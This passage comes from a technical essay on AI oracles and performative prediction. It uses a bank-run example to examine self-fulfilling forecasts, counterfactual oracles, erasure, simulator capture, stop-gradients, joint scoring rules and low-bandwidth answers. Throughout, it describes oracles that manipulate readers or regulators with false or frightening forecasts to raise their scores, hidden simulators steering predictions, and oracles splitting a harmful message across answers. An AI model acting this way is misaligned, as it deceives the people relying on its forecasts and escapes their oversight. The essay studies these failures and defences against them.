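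Armstrong drew the curve to make each design show its characteristic behaviour, so the percentages have no wider meaning. Comparing the deluded and counterfactual oracles is still useful, because they differ only in which outcomes they learn from. Both use the same crude method, and neither has any information about its own influence. Learning from different outcomes was enough to keep the counterfactual oracle away from the bad fixed point.

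Capture can't arise in the simulation, because all four oracles learn from outcomes that really come from the curve, and none considers other explanations of its data.

### What simulators write after an erasure

Christiano asked Armstrong whether a counterfactual oracle needs a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it doesn't. A system that predicts the next observation is enough, if its history can include a special message meaning "erased". The editor always asks for the best prediction assuming this message comes next. An ordinary predictor whose answers are published has to search for a number that will still be right once published. With the erasure assumption, Armstrong writes, "there are no loops in the definition".

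This version also gives the editor a rough test for manipulation, which is to ask for one forecast that assumes erasure and one that doesn't, and compare them. If the bank's numbers are 10% and 90%, publishing the forecast accounts for most of the 90%. A captured oracle could easily pass this test, because it might give 81% both times.

The reason is that a predictor of this kind conditions on the erasure as it would on any other observation. Let $v_k$ be the weight that hypothesis $k$ has after the data so far, $D$. Then

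$$P(\text{run}\mid D,E) = \frac{\sum_k v_k\,P_k(E\mid D)\,P_k(\text{run}\mid D,E)}{\sum_k v_k\,P_k(E\mid D)}.$$

An erasure multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave it, and each hypothesis then makes its own prediction about what follows. A simulator hypothesis can predict both the erasure and what comes after it. Its simulators copy the deposit figures, the headlines and the editor's question, then write the message that means "erased", and then write that the bank suffered a run.

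If the simulators copy the erasure rate along with everything else, the multiplication doesn't change the odds. A captured program with odds of 8 to 1 before conditioning has the same odds afterwards, and the forecast is still 81%. This forecast is the oracle's actual estimate of what happens when nobody reads its answer, but the estimate is wrong.

Simulators could do better by showing erasures more often than they really happen. Suppose a simulator hypothesis starts at odds of only 1 to 100 against the true program. It predicts a 90% chance of a run where the truth is 10%, so it barely moves the forecast, which is 10.8%. Now suppose the simulators erase one answer in ten where the real newspaper erases one in a thousand. Conditioning on erasure multiplies their odds by

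$$\frac{1/10}{1/1000} = 100,$$

which makes the odds even and raises the forecast to 50%.

The oracle would soon give little probability to a hypothesis in which one answer in ten is always erased, because real erasures are much rarer. A hundred printed answers in a row would lower its odds by a factor of more than 30,000. But the simulators can match the real rate for years and raise it to one in ten only for the question they care about. If the newspaper then prints the answer, that one observation lowers the odds of the simulation hypothesis by about 10%, and by then people have read the forecast.

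The boost is limited because no hypothesis can give an erasure a probability above one. If one answer in a thousand is really erased, the odds can rise by at most a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits. If the editor erased one answer in ten, the factor would be at most 10, and the hypothesis that started at 1 to 100 could raise the forecast to no more than about 17%. Conditioning can also work against simulators. If they left the drawer out of their simulation, their hypotheses give an erasure zero probability and are ruled out.

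Dai lists this problem first among those that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved, and calls it "benign induction". In his version, the simulators change the training signal at some moment. The oracle on the real Earth has the same data as the simulated one, so it too gives the answer that suits the simulators. Dai thought it was misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs "both safe and useful".

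Armstrong and O'Rourke correctly prove that the oracle will report its expectation given an erasure, and that this expectation can't depend on the answer. Both results hold even for a captured oracle, but the proof takes the expectation as given.

Dai's list also mentions a "Zoo Earth", an idea discussed in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. A civilisation with many galaxies could build real planets that resemble ours, rather than simulate them, and interfere at the right moment. The post's example is close to an erasure. People ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after a year's thought, and the aliens use tiny machines to change what that person writes. The random number generator on such a planet would be real, so the erasure rate would match ours without any effort from the aliens.

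### Does a rare event look suspicious?

Hubinger and colleagues call the general problem "anthropic capture", and describe two ways it could affect a predictor. The predictor may already assign a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, in which case no condition helps. The condition itself may also raise that probability. For example, assuming a lucky output from a true random number generator can make a simulation more likely, because such a convenient output may be more probable in a simulation than in reality. The calculation with 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 is an example of this second problem.

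They doubt that any choice of condition can solve the problem, because anything the editor conditions on could also happen in the simulation. If he chooses a condition that isn't too improbable, it will only slightly strengthen the predictor's belief that it is being simulated. But the predictor already holds that belief to some degree, which limits how safe the forecast can be, however likely the condition is.

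They do see a good reason to use a random draw. The editor could skip the generator and ask what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the most likely explanation might be that a deceptive AI system had taken control. If everyone knows that the newspaper hides one forecast in a thousand at random, the random draw can explain why a forecast was ignored. Some risk remains, because the predictor may give weight to the possibility that a hostile system has tampered with the generator.

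Secrecy could help against a hostile system of that kind. In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and evhub, 2022), Adam Jermyn noted that a manipulator gains from a condition only if it can anticipate it. Suppose the generator prints a number from 1 to 1,000, and the editor decides which number means "erase" only after the number is on paper. A system that tampered with the generator beforehand would hit the right number no more often than chance, one time in a thousand. Simulators don't have to guess, because they write what the oracle sees after the question arrives, so they can read the condition first and then fulfil it.

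### Waiting for simulators to make a mistake

One might hope that erased answers would expose the simulators. Each erasure gives the oracle an example of what happens when nobody reads its forecast, and a hypothesis that predicts these examples incorrectly loses weight.

This works once the simulators have written something false, because one quiet week is then enough to remove a three-bit lead. Until then, the captured program fits the erased weeks as well as the true one does, so those weeks can't be used to tell the two apart. A commenter under *Some problems with making induction benign* concluded that a long period of passive observation is no defence, because attackers will make their hypothesis go wrong only late.

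Erasure adds a difficulty because the captured program need only be wrong about erased weeks. Suppose it agrees with the true program about everything that happens after publication. If the newspaper prints the captured forecast of 81%, depositors react and the chance of a run rises to 83%, as both programs predict. Whether or not a run follows, the oracle can't learn which program is right. It can learn that only from an erased week, and only one answer in a thousand is erased. If the simulators distorted every forecast from some day on, people would read 999 false ones on average before one was erased. If they distorted a single forecast, there would be a 99.9% chance that people read it.

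Christiano's guarantee about randomly chosen training examples doesn't rule this out. Under that guarantee, an oracle with a low error rate on the erased answers should have about the same error rate on the others. In a thousand days the newspaper's oracle answers a million questions, and the draw erases about a thousand of the answers. If 3,000 of the million answers were false, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the erased answers was false. An error rate of 0.3% would be excellent for weather forecasts, but simulators would choose which 0.3% of the answers were false.

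More frequent erasures would catch the simulators sooner and reduce the most they could gain by faking erasures. If the editor erased half of all answers, people would read an average of only one false forecast before an erasure caught one, and faked erasures could at most double the simulators' odds. But half of the newspaper's questions would go unanswered, and the question about the bank would have a 50% chance of being among them.

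## Choosing a self-consistent forecast

Erasure can't produce a forecast of what will happen once the newspaper has printed a number. For that, the oracle has to publish a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss two ways to get one without rewarding the oracle for steering the bank. Developers could train an oracle that reports fixed points but has no reason to prefer one to another. Or they could use the oracle only for questions that have a single fixed point, and only if they would be content for it to come true.

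Either approach would remove much of the performative problem but would not remove capture, because the oracle uses its own beliefs about how readers will react to work out which forecasts are self-consistent.

### Judging a forecast by the week it produced

An oracle that maximises $S(p, f(p))$ can gain by changing the outcome. Performative stability takes away that gain by holding the outcome's probability still. Suppose the newspaper has printed $p^*$, which makes the chance of a run $f(p^*)$. The forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have had a higher expected score in that same week:

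$$p^* \in \arg\max_p S(p, f(p^*)).$$

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the report with the best expected score when outcomes follow $f(p^*)$ is $f(p^*)$ itself, so a stable forecast must satisfy $p^* = f(p^*)$. Conversely, every fixed point of $f$ is a stable forecast.

For the calmer bank, $f(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p$, and a forecast of 5% is performatively optimal. But printing that forecast makes the chance of a run 16.25%. Given that chance, a report of 16.25% would have scored better that week, so 5% isn't stable. The only stable forecast is 20%.

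Oesterheld and colleagues also describe stability as a game between two players. The forecaster chooses a forecast to match the other player's probability, and the other player chooses that probability to match what the forecast would cause. If they move at the same time, the game is in equilibrium only when the forecast is a fixed point. If the forecaster moves first and knows that the other player will respond, it can exploit the response, and its best choice is again the performatively optimal forecast.

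Machine-learning researchers often value stability for a different reason. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats a stable forecast mainly as an easier target that may be close to the performative optimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that it may also be far from the optimum. Missing the optimum is no great loss for the newspaper, since the optimal forecast for the original bank is that a run is certain.

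Stability alone doesn't determine which fixed point to choose, because several can be stable. At the original bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all are. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on how oracles might generalise from their training, consider an event for which forecasts of 80% and 30% would both be accurate once published. An oracle that maximises its expected score would report 80%, because the event is more predictable at 80% than at 30%. An oracle that just reports its estimate wouldn't favour either forecast.

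They think training on past data might produce the second kind, because it is simpler. Both kinds have to estimate probabilities, but the score maximiser also has to work out which report scores best, which never helps in training. This is a reasonable guess, though nobody has tested it on a capable oracle. It also doesn't explain how an oracle with no preference ends up with 80% or 30%.

### The bank from two starting points

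The oracle's search method can settle the matter. In repeated risk minimisation, which *Performative Prediction* introduced in 2020, the newspaper prints a forecast, finds the forecast that would have scored best against the resulting chance of a run, and prints that one next:

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_p S(p, f(p_t)).$$

Under a strictly proper rule the right-hand side is just $f(p_t)$, so each forecast is the true chance that the previous one produced. This is what happens when people ask an oracle the same question repeatedly, and at the original bank it drives forecasts away from 60%:

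| Updates | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

The slope of the response function explains the pattern. Near 10% the slope is 0.4, so each update leaves about four tenths of the distance to 10%. Near 90% it is 0.64, so the forecasts settle more slowly. Near 60% it is 1.225, so any small distance from 60% grows by more than a fifth with each update. A forecast of 60% is performatively stable by definition, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

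Oesterheld and colleagues think an oracle that drifts to a fixed point in this way could be safer than one that maximises its score, because it reports its beliefs and doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. This matters if the goal might lead it to seek ever stronger ways to influence people. But after a 90% forecast, the depositors' bank is just as likely to fail whether the oracle aimed for that number or drifted there.

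If the slope stays between −1 and 1 everywhere, retraining reaches the same fixed point from any starting forecast. Otherwise, it may never settle. For the bank whose deposit guarantee takes effect when the forecast reaches 30%, retraining alternates between forecasts of 40% and 5%, each wrong by 35 points. *Performative Prediction* has a similar example in which the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

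Some variants take smaller steps. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one that penalises large jumps between updates. Smaller steps can help when readers overreact and the forecasts overshoot, but the guaranteed bank has no accurate forecast, so no step size can produce one.

### Leaving the depositors out of the gradient

Gradient descent follows the derivative of the expected score, which for the quadratic rule and two outcomes is

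$$4\,(f(p) - p) + 4f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

The first term moves the forecast towards the true chance of a run. The second comes from the forecast's influence on that chance. At the original bank's fixed point of 90%, the first term is zero and the second is about 1.02, which pushes the forecast up towards certainty. At 10%, the second term is −0.64, which pushes the forecast down towards the reassuring headline of 3%.

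A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating the derivative. Applying it to $f(p)$ removes the second term and leaves $4(f(p) - p)$, which is zero only at a fixed point.

Ordinary training on real outcomes already does this. The oracle makes a forecast, and at the end of the week somebody records whether there was a run. The training procedure calculates how the score on that record would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different. It can't calculate how the record itself would have changed, because it can't differentiate through the depositors' response to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update equals the stop-gradient update. They also prove that, with small enough steps, forecasts that begin close to a fixed point converge to it if the outcome's response to the forecast is weak enough there. Under the quadratic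 scoring rule, a response slope between −1 and 1 is enough.

Other training methods put the second term back. A method that tries different forecasts and reinforces the ones that score well will count their influence, because the scores depend partly on how readers respond. At the original bank, an oracle that kept a table of the average quadratic score for each printed forecast, and picked the best entry, would eventually announce that a run was certain. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing several training procedures and keeping the one with the highest total score over a year of published forecasts. Even if each procedure used a stop-gradient, the comparison would still count the forecasts' influence on the outcomes.

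Even with a stop-gradient, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge, training may produce a model that pursues a different objective on new questions.

### Regret and markets

Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar result using regret, which compares the oracle's total score with that of a rival forecaster. Their rival sees each printed forecast and knows what chance of a run it produces, but not whether a run will happen. The rival's best report is always $f(p_t)$, and that report doesn't affect the bank. Under some technical conditions, including a continuous response, the oracle's average regret falls to zero if and only if its average error does.

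This measure ranks the bank's forecasts very differently from the score. Forecasting a run with certainty scores highest, but the exaggeration adds about 0.006 to the oracle's regret each week it makes that forecast. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both score lower but have zero regret. An oracle with no regret can move between the two from week to week, since the theorem doesn't require it to settle on one.

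The choice of rival matters. If the rival's forecast were printed instead of the oracle's and scored on the outcomes it caused, the oracle would have no regret only if its own score approached the performatively optimal one. The oracle would then go back to announcing that a run is certain.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) use a weaker benchmark, the best single forecast in hindsight, kept for the whole period. An algorithm has no regret in this sense if its average loss approaches that of the benchmark. They prove that a random mixture of all the models the algorithm has produced is then approximately stable, however people respond. The response can be discontinuous, and the predictions can change the features of the data as well as the outcomes.

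Suppose the guaranteed bank's oracle always prints the share of past weeks that had a run. That share tends to rise when it is below 30% and fall when it is at 30% or above, so the forecasts gather around 30%. No single forecast would have done better on the same record. But a stable mixture is a much weaker guarantee than an accurate forecast. As with Perdomo's randomised forecasts, the average is accurate but the errors in individual weeks are large, here about 14 points on average.

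Farina and Perdomo accept this weaker standard because a single stable model may not exist, and may be infeasible to compute when it does. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines whether retraining fails under strong influence because it is a poor method or because the problem is hard. Farina and Perdomo cite a recent proof that the general problem is as hard as a large class of equilibrium problems with no known efficient solution. A single yes-or-no question with a smooth response is easy by comparison, since the oracle can search for the point where the response curve crosses the diagonal. Finding a stable forecast by experiment is also risky, because every trial publishes a headline that might start a run. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that finds stable mixtures with exponentially fewer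 trials.

A prediction market also weakens the incentive to steer the outcome. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, each trader submits a forecast, and the newspaper prints the average, weighted by the traders' capital. A proper scoring rule pays each trader for their own forecast. A trader with a hundredth of the capital therefore has only a hundredth of the influence on the printed forecast, but takes the full scoring penalty for a misreport.

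At the calmer bank, a single trader with all the capital is in the oracle's position and reports 5%. With a hundred equal traders, the equilibrium forecast is 19.9%, and the true chance of a run is then 19.98%. This result assumes that every trader knows the response function, that the traders act independently, and that the market reaches an equilibrium. A hundred copies of the same AI system might instead reason that they will all report the same number, and choose it as a single large trader would. At the original bank, a market of many small traders could still settle at 90%.

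### Better rules and uneven stakes

Some developers might prefer to leave the oracle maximising its score and change the scoring rule. For two outcomes, let $G(p)$ be the expected score of reporting $p$ when $p$ is the true probability. If the highest-scoring forecast is neither 0% nor 100%, its error satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The slope $G'$ measures how much the oracle gains when the true probability moves, and the curvature $G''$ measures how large the penalty for a misreport is. The curvature has to be large compared with the slope at every forecast to keep the error small. If $G(p) = e^{Kp}$, the ratio $G'/G''$ is $1/K$ at every forecast, so the error is the slope of the response divided by $K$. With $K = 100$, the calmer bank's oracle reports 20.3% when the true chance is 20.1%. Under the quadratic rule, it reported 5%.

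Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this works in general for two outcomes. For any limit on the slope of the response and any tolerance for error, there is a proper scoring rule whose highest-scoring report is within that tolerance.

The drawback is that this rule penalizes some mistakes far more than others. With $K = 100$, the penalty for overstating a true probability of 30% by one point is about 22,000 times the penalty for overstating 20% by one point. Between 20% and 80%, the ratio is $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. An AI system trained this way would have almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right. A human expert might earn millions for care at one probability and a few cents at another. A cleverer formula can't avoid this. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with a small guaranteed error has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially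 as the guaranteed error shrinks, even among probabilities between a quarter and three quarters.

With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast is then a point in a triangle, and $G$ is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Honest reports on the same contour line of this surface get the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response in which moving the report along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill, towards a more predictable outcome. Moving the report lowers the score only slightly, because the surface slopes in nearly the same direction all along a short stretch of contour, and the uphill movement raises the score by more. This construction doesn't work with two outcomes, because a forecast is then a point on a line and can't move sideways.

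This impossibility result doesn't rule out a tolerable rule for three outcomes, because the minimum error in the proof is proportional to the oracle's influence, with a small constant. If moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the truth by a tenth of a point, the proof guarantees an error of only about a tenth of a point. Real errors could be much larger, and in the simulations they often were with ordinary rules.

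Scoring rules have a more serious problem at the original bank. Because $G$ is convex, an oracle that maximises its score never picks a fixed point that lies between two others, so it avoids 60%. The quadratic rule treats 10% and 90% alike, but the exponential rule rewards higher probabilities more. Under the exponential rule, the oracle reports about 91.5%, and the chance of a run becomes 90.9%. The forecast is off by only about 0.6 percentage points, but the bank probably fails. A reversed rule that rewards low probabilities more would lead the oracle to report about 9%. To choose that rule, a designer must decide in advance which outcome is better, and oracles were attractive partly because nobody would have to tell them this.

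### One acceptable answer

Restricting the oracle to questions with a single fixed point avoids the need to choose between forecasts. The calmer bank has only one, because its response to any change in the forecast is smaller than the change itself. The restriction rules out the original bank, which has three fixed points, and the guaranteed bank, which has none.

The editor must also be content with the answer. Rubi and Johannes conjecture that fixed points will usually look good to their readers, because people who foresee a bad result from their own actions will act differently. They admit an exception when each person benefits from acting as everyone expects, such as by selling shares before a predicted fall. A bank run is another such case, even though all the depositors would prefer the bank to stay open.

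They also suggest making the answer unique by design. The oracle would forecast what happens if people read a simpler oracle's number instead of its own. If the simpler oracle always prints 30%, the answer for the original bank is 24.6%. This forecast doesn't depend on itself, but it isn't a fixed point either, because printing it lowers the chance of a run to 19.5%. The answer also depends on the simpler oracle's number. If the simpler oracle always prints 80%, the answer is 82.1%.

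The uniqueness test requires knowing the response function. The editor could study how depositors reacted to past headlines, but for an unusual question he may have nothing better than the oracle's own estimate.

### A fixed point of the wrong curve

In their main analysis, Oesterheld and colleagues use $f$ for the oracle's own beliefs about what each forecast would cause, and assume that the oracle is highly capable and knowledgeable. That assumption fails if the oracle's prior is captured. The response function it believes in may then differ from the true one, and a procedure that finds fixed points will find those of the believed function.

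The following example is worked here and doesn't come from their paper. Suppose another bank has the true response function

$$f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p.$$

Its only fixed point is 10%, so it passes the editor's test. Now suppose the oracle gives half its weight to this response and half to a simulator hypothesis on which the chance of a run is 90% whatever the newspaper prints. The believed response function is the average of the two:

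$$\hat f(p) = \tfrac12(0.05 + 0.5p) + \tfrac12(0.9) = 0.475 + 0.25p.$$

It too has exactly one fixed point, at $0.475/0.75 \approx 63.3\%$. If the oracle starts at 10% and runs repeated risk minimisation on its own beliefs, its forecasts go to 50%, 60%, 62.5% and 63.1%. They approach 63.3% from any other start as well. The newspaper prints 63.3%, and the true chance of a run is then $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.633$, or 36.7%.

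The oracle honestly reported the only forecast that matched its beliefs. Yet that forecast overstates the chance of a run by 26.7 points, and publishing it has raised that chance by the same amount, from 10% to 36.7%. The simulator hypothesis would still do some harm with much less weight. If it had only 10% of the weight, the oracle would forecast about 25% and the chance of a run would be about 17%.

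The other methods fail in the same way when they rely on the oracle's beliefs. A stop-gradient deletes the term for influence but leaves $\hat f(p) - p$, which is zero at 63.3%. A market of many small traders who all share the captured prior will agree on about the same number. A tuned scoring rule brings the report closer to what the oracle believes, which is no help when the belief is the problem. (If the believed function has several fixed points, capture can also affect which one the oracle reaches.)

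### Learning from what happened

One reply is that the newspaper shouldn't let the oracle iterate on its beliefs. Repeated risk minimisation can instead use real outcomes, which come from the true response function. If the newspaper prints 63.3% and measures how often runs follow, it gets 36.7%. Printing 36.7% gives 23.3%, and the next forecasts are 16.7% and 13.3%. The error halves each time, and no simulator can prevent this.

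This is right for questions that come up repeatedly. It can be slow, since the newspaper observes only whether a run happened, not its probability. Measuring a 36.7% chance with a standard error of five points takes about 93 independent weeks with the same headline. An oracle that reweights its hypotheses learns faster. After one week without a run, the simulator hypothesis falls from half the weight to 14%, because under that hypothesis such a week had only a 10% probability. The oracle's next self-consistent forecast is then 29%, and after a second week without a run the forecast is 13%.

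But simulators can save their false forecast for a single decisive question. Depositors will then have read the forecast before any outcome could show that it was wrong.

That outcome may also be misleading. With a published forecast of 63.3%, the chance of a run in the first week is 36.7%, and the simulator hypothesis had given a run a probability of 90%. A run would therefore raise that hypothesis to 71% of the oracle's weight, and the bank may not survive to provide a second observation.

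## Removing the reward for influence

Erasure scores only answers that nobody reads, so an oracle earns no reward by steering the bank. Other designs let people read the scored answers, but either cancel whatever the oracle could gain from people's reactions or leave it very few answers to choose from.

### Scoring oracles against each other

A forecast changes the outcome because somebody acts on it, so one remedy is to ask the oracle what would happen under each action that person might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains why this fails with a single oracle. Suppose an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring forecast for these patients is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care.

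If the doctors ask for separate forecasts with and without extra care, the best-scoring answers are 90% without it and a higher figure with it. The doctors then see no point in giving the extra care, so nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false.

An oracle could mislead a banking regulator in the same way. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% if the regulator lends to the bank and 90% if it leaves the bank alone. An honest oracle expects 0.58 points under the quadratic rule, because the regulator will lend and the outcome will be hard to predict. An oracle that forecasts a 95% chance of a run after a loan expects 0.82, because the regulator will leave the bank alone and a run will be 90% likely.

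Hudson's solution is to put the same questions to two or more oracles and subtract the average score of the others from each oracle's own score. If the regulator takes action $a$, the true probabilities under that action are $q_a$, and oracle $i$ had forecast $p_{i,a}$, then its expected score is

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike and $n$ is the number of oracles. The scores always add up to zero. With two oracles, the quadratic rule and a yes-or-no question, the formula reduces to

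$$S_1 = 2(p_2 - q)^2 - 2(p_1 - q)^2.$$

The term $1 - 2q(1-q)$, which rewarded an oracle for making the outcome predictable, appears in both oracles' scores and cancels, leaving only their errors. If both forecasts are accurate, both oracles score zero whatever the regulator does, so neither gains by influencing the regulator's decision.

The regulator also needs a rule for which forecast to believe when the oracles disagree. In Hudson's main result, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both oracles falsely forecast a 95% chance of a run after a loan. The regulator leaves the bank alone and both oracles score zero. Either oracle could gain 0.845 points from its rival's error by switching to the true 30%, which would persuade the regulator to lend. False optimism also loses points, since an oracle that forecasts a 10% chance of a run if the regulator does nothing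 will lose 1.28 points to an honest rival when the regulator believes it.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the regulator takes the action it would have chosen with full information, and that every oracle is honest about that action. The proof assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that if the designer doesn't rank the outcomes in advance, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve the result, so training is unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

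The guarantee is weaker for actions the regulator doesn't take. The oracles have no reason to lie about them, but little reason to be careful. A rival can still exploit a large enough error. The regulator can get strictly honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among those it finds acceptable. Earlier methods for a single oracle required some chance of taking every action, including disastrous ones.

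An oracle can also influence the outcome if the actions are described vaguely. In one of Hudson's examples, a diner asks which restaurant to choose but doesn't specify the dish. The oracle could get the diner to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Describing the options in more detail gives the oracle less opportunity to do this but makes the list much longer. Hudson shows that the regulator can search the list by repeatedly splitting it in half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

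This design suits a regulator who reads the forecasts in private better than a newspaper, which can't list every way thousands of depositors might react. The newspaper could still print one oracle's forecast, show it to a second oracle, and keep the second oracle's forecast sealed. The second oracle then serves as the rival in the regret comparison, so the first no longer gains by announcing that a run is certain. Instead, it is indifferent between forecasting 10% and 90%.

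### Training influence out of a model

Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best based on the forecasts. Hudson let the training procedure calculate how each forecast would change the user's choice, so that models could learn to exploit this influence.

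The model trained without any safeguard became the most accurate about whichever action the user chose, because it steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user stopped getting better results. The worse the model's forecast for an action, the more training encouraged it to keep the user away from that action, so the error went uncorrected.

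Hudson tried two zero-sum versions. One scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Under both versions, accuracy improved for the chosen action and across all actions, and the user's results kept improving.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the user. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a stop-gradient on the user's choice, which just removes the incentive to steer. The frozen-copy version did about as well as the stop-gradient, as expected, because the two produce nearly identical updates. The dropout version removed the steering faster and further, and gave the user better results.

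The advantage over simply removing the incentive was statistically significant, but the advantage over the frozen-copy version was not, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from competition and how much from having two different forecasts. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the user chooses the disputed action. An earlier version, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), instead suggested that the user tried a wider range of actions during training. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

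The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two forecasters or first trained the models on historical data. But the world was tiny, and both forecasters came from the same model.

### A short list of answers

Besides the counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers its designers consider safe. If the list contains just "yes" and "no", the oracle cannot write a message that persuades someone to release it. In Armstrong's simulation, the oracle with 11 possible answers never found the cheating answer because it wasn't on the list.

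An oracle limited to one bit of output can still start a bank run. Suppose it can print only "run" or "no run" and earns a point for being right, and its readers treat these answers as forecasts of 100% and 0%. At the original bank, "run" would come true 94.6% of the time if printed, and "no run" 91.9% of the time, so the oracle prints "run".

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this problem and recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or leaves the page blank. The question about the original bank fails this test because "no run" is the best answer if the page is blank. The question about the calmer bank passes if the chance of a run without a forecast is below 50%, because "no run" is then the best answer either way. But to apply the test, the editor has to know roughly how readers will respond.

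A safer list for the original bank might contain only 0%, 10% and so on up to 50%. An oracle that maximises its quadratic score would then choose 0%, and the true chance of a run would be 8.1%. The restriction works because the editor has removed the frightening answers, but to do that the editor must decide in advance that a run is the outcome to avoid. With this list, the newspaper also can't adequately warn readers about a bank that is almost certain to fail.

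Combining several short answers to recover the lost detail can be dangerous. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits but need ten bits to identify one of 1,024 possible answers. They could get five bits from each of two oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the designers can check and reward the first answer before running the second oracle. Otherwise, the oracles might each give a harmless half of a harmful message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it maximized its total reward across them, so its reward must depend only on the current answer.

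Short answers can still be useful for questions that are hard to score. For example, a funder could ask the oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, then fund that project and another picked at random. The funder would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, without having to define success in advance.

### What past data can't teach

All these rules specify what the oracle should gain from an answer, but training may not produce an oracle that pursues only that gain. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data. Its answers never affected those outcomes, so different ways of choosing an answer can fit the data equally well and give different answers only once people read the forecasts.

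Here are three policies an oracle might learn, applied to the original bank:

| Learned policy | Forecast for a past event with a 10% chance | Forecast printed for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as if nobody will read the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Give an answer that will be accurate once people read it | 10% | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Maximise the expected quadratic score | 10% | 100% |

More historical data wouldn't distinguish between these policies. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing what to predict. They think this would be the safest kind of oracle. But they also think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

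The policies can also differ in how far ahead they look. For example, an oracle might optimise for being right in hindsight rather than for giving the best forecast at the time. After forecasting a bank run, it could use its answer to a later question to frighten depositors and make the earlier forecast come true. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all future questions would benefit from being asked many easy questions in quick succession, while one that minimises its total error would benefit from being asked as few questions as possible.

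People already train language models on how their forecasts turn out. The method in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) has a model write pairs of forecasts with reasons, ranks each pair by how close each forecast came to what happened, and trains the model on the rankings. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 5% ranks above one of 10%. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learned when to search for information by training on prediction-market questions. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%. These results measure forecasting skill and don't show what either model would do if its forecast could change the outcome.

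### Learners that changed their own data

An older set of experiments is more informative about influence, though it used much simpler learners. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that could improve their performance by changing the data they would later face. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the system behaves as though it weren't there. A small change to the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same.

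In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next turn. The learner can therefore give up some accuracy now to make its future task easier.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current turn, but reduces the next turn's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperation would show that it was giving up current reward for future reward.

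Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests, but learners often failed when the researchers added population-based training with large populations. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still learned only from its current reward, but selection favoured those whose earlier choices had made their present task easier.

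The failure also occurred without selection among a population, in three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate on turns when it was already receiving the benefit of earlier cooperation. That benefit wrongly raised its estimate of the value of cooperating now, and in those three runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

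Krueger and colleagues then tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment went to the next. This brought failures close to the normal level in most cases, although a population of ten with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation wouldn't solve the bank's problem, because the oracle benefits from a frightening forecast in the same week, before anyone can move it to another town.

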